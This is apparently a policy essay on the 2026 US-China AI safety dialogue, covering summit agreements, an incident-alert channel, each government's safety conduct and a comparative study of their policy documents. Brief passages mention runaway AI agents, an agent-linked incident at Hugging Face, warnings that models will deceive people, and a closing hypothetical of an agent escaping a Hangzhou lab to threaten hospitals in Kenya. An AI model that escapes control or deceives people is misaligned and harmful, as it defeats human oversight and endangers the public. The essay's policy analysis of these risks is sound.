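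It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet in Shenzhen, and in early November that the summit there would advance the dialogue. He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting and Bessent had planned to travel to China for it, so the two may have held a round without announcing it. But on 24 November a photo caption in Caixin still listed the next dialogue for November. The event notice for Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online discussion on 23 November, listed how the two countries were "moving forward" as a topic, which does not show whether the round took place.

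The trade talks were easier to follow than the AI talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, and said that its agricultural working group would meet soon. Neither government has given a similar account of a second round of AI talks, so that round cannot yet count as something they have done.

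| Meeting | Who led on AI | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump and Xi, with trade and economic officials preparing | To start a dialogue between governments | How the dialogue would work |
| New York, September | He Lifeng and Bessent | To meet again | China's public answer to the proposal for incident alerts |
| Washington, September | Trump and Xi | A dialogue, with another exchange by or in November, and an incident channel | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
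| Shenzhen, November | Trump and Xi | According to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions | China's confirmation, the result of any second round and the opening of the channel |

### How Washington answered the language of responsibility

The closest American reply to Xi's September remark about capability and responsibility came from Bessent on 10 November, when he spoke in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Zoellick had addressed the same organisation in 2005, when he asked China to become a responsible stakeholder. While Zoellick described what China should do, Bessent said both countries would need to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

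Bessent thus accepted that leading in AI brings responsibilities, but did not say what they were or to whom the two countries owed them. His reasons for the dialogue were mostly practical. He wanted to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

The speech did add to the agenda. Bessent expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. The September announcements had not mentioned testing. In the Caixin article with the photo caption, Gilad Abiri likewise proposes that the next round discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

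Now Finance reports that in September Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, rather than a group of agents, was to blame for the incident at Hugging Face, and that laboratories could slow down their research whenever they liked. This is a sensible view of who should answer for the accident, but it leaves out the government's part, since Washington can require tests and OpenAI cannot make its competitors slow down.

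Trump was willing to talk but resisted limits. At the White House talks on 24 September, he told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue, according to Xinhua. The same day he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

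Bessent saw American leadership as a source of responsibilities, while Trump saw it as a reason to avoid new rules. A single policy can fit both views, because governments can report accidents and compare tests without regulating anyone. Under that policy, the United States would fulfil a duty to talk but leave most restraint to its companies.

### Safety conduct outside the talks

Chinese leaders have issued many warnings about AI, collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang criticised "reckless competition among countries" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In July 2026, Xi called for constantly improved measures to prevent a loss of control.

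Most of the memo is statements, which are poor evidence of conduct, but it also includes one new institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025. Its leaders include Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Setting up the association required little of Beijing, but it gives foreign safety researchers someone to talk to.

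China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Its signatories agreed that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries should address them together. The declaration wasn't binding, but signing it still had some meaning because governments could refuse. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which was separate from the military AI summit held in the same city that September. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, nevertheless joined the companies' safety pledges at the May summit.

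In February 2025 the two countries reversed their positions when China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit and the United States declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Neither country has signed consistently, and signing did not require a government to change its plans in any of these cases.

China's AI safety framework of September 2025 lists loss of control and misuse for weapons among AI's risks and recommends countermeasures. It is the second version of a document that a national standards committee first issued in 2024. Fu cites the framework as a sign of China's sense of responsibility. It is useful guidance and took real work to write, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

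In November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. This remains an intention, and China's cabinet had earlier put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without submitting one in either year. A law that made Chinese developers delay or withdraw a dangerous model would be much better evidence of restraint than anything the Chinese government has announced so far.

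China already requires companies whose generative AI or recommendation systems could influence public opinion to file their algorithms and security assessments with the internet regulator. These rules are burdensome, but controlling public opinion also protects the Communist Party. A rule's burden on companies is therefore not enough to show that a government is acting on a duty to the world. It also matters whether the rule protects people abroad, as a Chinese rule against helping users make biological weapons would. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 draft of a national safety standard mentioned using AI to create chemical or biological weapons, and that a later draft removed the passage. The drafting committee may have planned to cover the subject elsewhere, so the deletion alone does not prove a lack of concern.

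Both governments have also turned away from restraint. When Americans discussed a coordinated slowdown in September, Beijing's spokesperson dismissed the discussion as fear-mongering. In January 2025, Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers to notify the government when they trained models above a certain threshold of computing power. The order placed a real burden on American companies and was aimed at the kind of model that could endanger other countries. Trump removed it without asking China for anything similar.

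### What the two countries' policy documents have in common

The two countries' stated policies overlap more than their conduct suggests. In a 2025 study, Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They included laws, standards, executive orders, company reports and two draft laws by Chinese scholars. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling people at home, so the study is a partial check on whether Beijing shows the same concerns at home as abroad.

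Researchers who could read both languages went through the documents line by line and marked passages that mentioned any of eight kinds of risk or any of a longer list of ways to govern AI. They collected 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. For each risk and each approach, they judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly. "Strong" meant most or all of the material agreed, and "weak" meant most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

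| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; unexplainable decisions; failure in unusual conditions; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities | Testing models; outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI-made content |
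| Weak | Loss of privacy | Assessing risks; disclosing information; legal liability; limits on data and computing power |

Agreement was strongest on ordinary product safety and weaker on the dangers that make US–China talks urgent. For instance, a Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but classed such help as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused on whether a model made chemical weapons easier to build than the internet already did. The researchers found some Chinese concern about AI systems escaping human control, but much more discussion of it in the United States. Chinese attention to that danger has grown since the researchers collected their material.

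The study is limited as evidence of how the two governments have acted. Biden's order supplied much of the American material, and Trump cancelled it before the study appeared. Nearly half the Chinese documents came from companies, which do not speak for the Chinese government. Two researchers judged each case of overlap separately and then resolved their disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how consistently its members had marked the passages. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that documents may not show how governments carry out their policies.

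Similar wording also does not show a shared sense of duty. Officials in two countries may write similar rules because they are regulating the same technology, or because one has read the other's work. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, discussed American model tests in its own report. The study is more useful as a guide to what the two governments could discuss. It recommends official talks on testing models for capabilities that threaten national security, and on keeping such models from non-state actors. Bessent raised both subjects in 2026, but they are obvious enough that he could have thought of them without the study.

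### Whether the appeal to duty caused the talks

The appeal to duty cannot explain why the talks resumed in 2026, because the argument stayed much the same while the governments' actions changed. Fu says she was making it in 2019, and Chinese scholars repeated it in 2024, yet the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after Geneva.

Fear of an accident is a better explanation, at least on the American side. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said he wanted protocols for runaway agents and for non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. A government worried about accidents would ask for an incident channel. Two governments mainly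 concerned for people with no say in AI development would be less likely to design this one, since neither has promised to warn anyone but the other.

There is less evidence of what Beijing feared. Xi has spoken of misuse and loss of control, and Xiao has warned that one government could mistake an accident for an attack. But the Americans proposed the alerts, and China publicly accepted them only at the end of the state visit.

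China may have accepted the channel to help secure an extension of the tariff truce. The September talks covered AI and tariffs together, and both the truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were due to end on 10 November. By the end of the Washington summit, China had accepted the channel and the two sides had a new trade arrangement. Ng reports that the truce now runs until 10 January 2027. No official has described such a bargain, however, and the exclusion of chip controls suggests that Beijing did not get the concession it wanted most. AI may have been included in the trade talks simply because He and Bessent were already meeting regularly.

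Summit politics is the explanation that best fits the timing of the talks. Leaders who meet three times in a year need something to announce each time, and an incident channel sounds important but requires little of them. The AI session in New York came just before one summit, and Bessent planned the next session for another. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an integral part of the vision for a "constructive" and stable relationship between the countries. If so, Beijing may value the AI talks partly because they help the relationship.

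Chinese accounts of the private meetings offer little evidence that duty was a motive. Xi spoke of responsibility at the White House welcome ceremony, but Xinhua's account of the talks that followed does not use the word, and neither do its accounts of Shenzhen. On 11 November Wang Yi told US Secretary of State Marco Rubio that stable relations were a rational choice based on each country's own interests and their common ones, according to 上游新闻's *深圳APEC会议前夕，中美多领域沟通密集展开* (2026). Wang was describing the whole relationship rather than the AI talks, and governments leave much out of their readouts. Still, Chinese officials had several chances to present the cooperation as a duty and mostly gave other reasons.

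The appeal to duty may nevertheless have made agreement easier. Accepting a proposal from Washington can look like yielding to pressure, especially to Chinese critics who suspect American motives. If China has its own responsibility to manage AI, it can present accepting the proposal as doing its part as a major country. Xi's speech came after Bessent's proposal and before the announcement that both sides had agreed, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. On the public evidence, fear of incidents best explains what the Americans asked for, and the summits best explain when the two sides agreed. The appeal to duty probably helped Beijing justify a decision it had other reasons to make.

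Later events could help distinguish these explanations. If the trade truce lapses in January and the AI talks continue, bargaining over tariffs cannot be sustaining them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If officials keep meeting through a long period with no summit ahead, rather than stopping as they did after Geneva, the leaders' need for announcements will also look less important.

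Separating duty from fear is harder, because both give governments a reason to report accidents. Private records would help most. Sullivan has described the American side of the negotiations before Lima, and a Chinese participant could one day do the same for 2026. Duty would look like a real motive if the records showed officials in Beijing arguing among themselves that China owed other countries a warning system, even with nothing to gain from Washington.

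How the governments use the channel could also provide evidence. Even a government moved only by fear would warn its rival of an accident if it expected the rival to discover it and blame it. But suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and threatened hospitals in Kenya, and Washington did not know. Beijing might hope for some credit if it warned Nairobi at once, but it would also be admitting a failure it could have kept secret.
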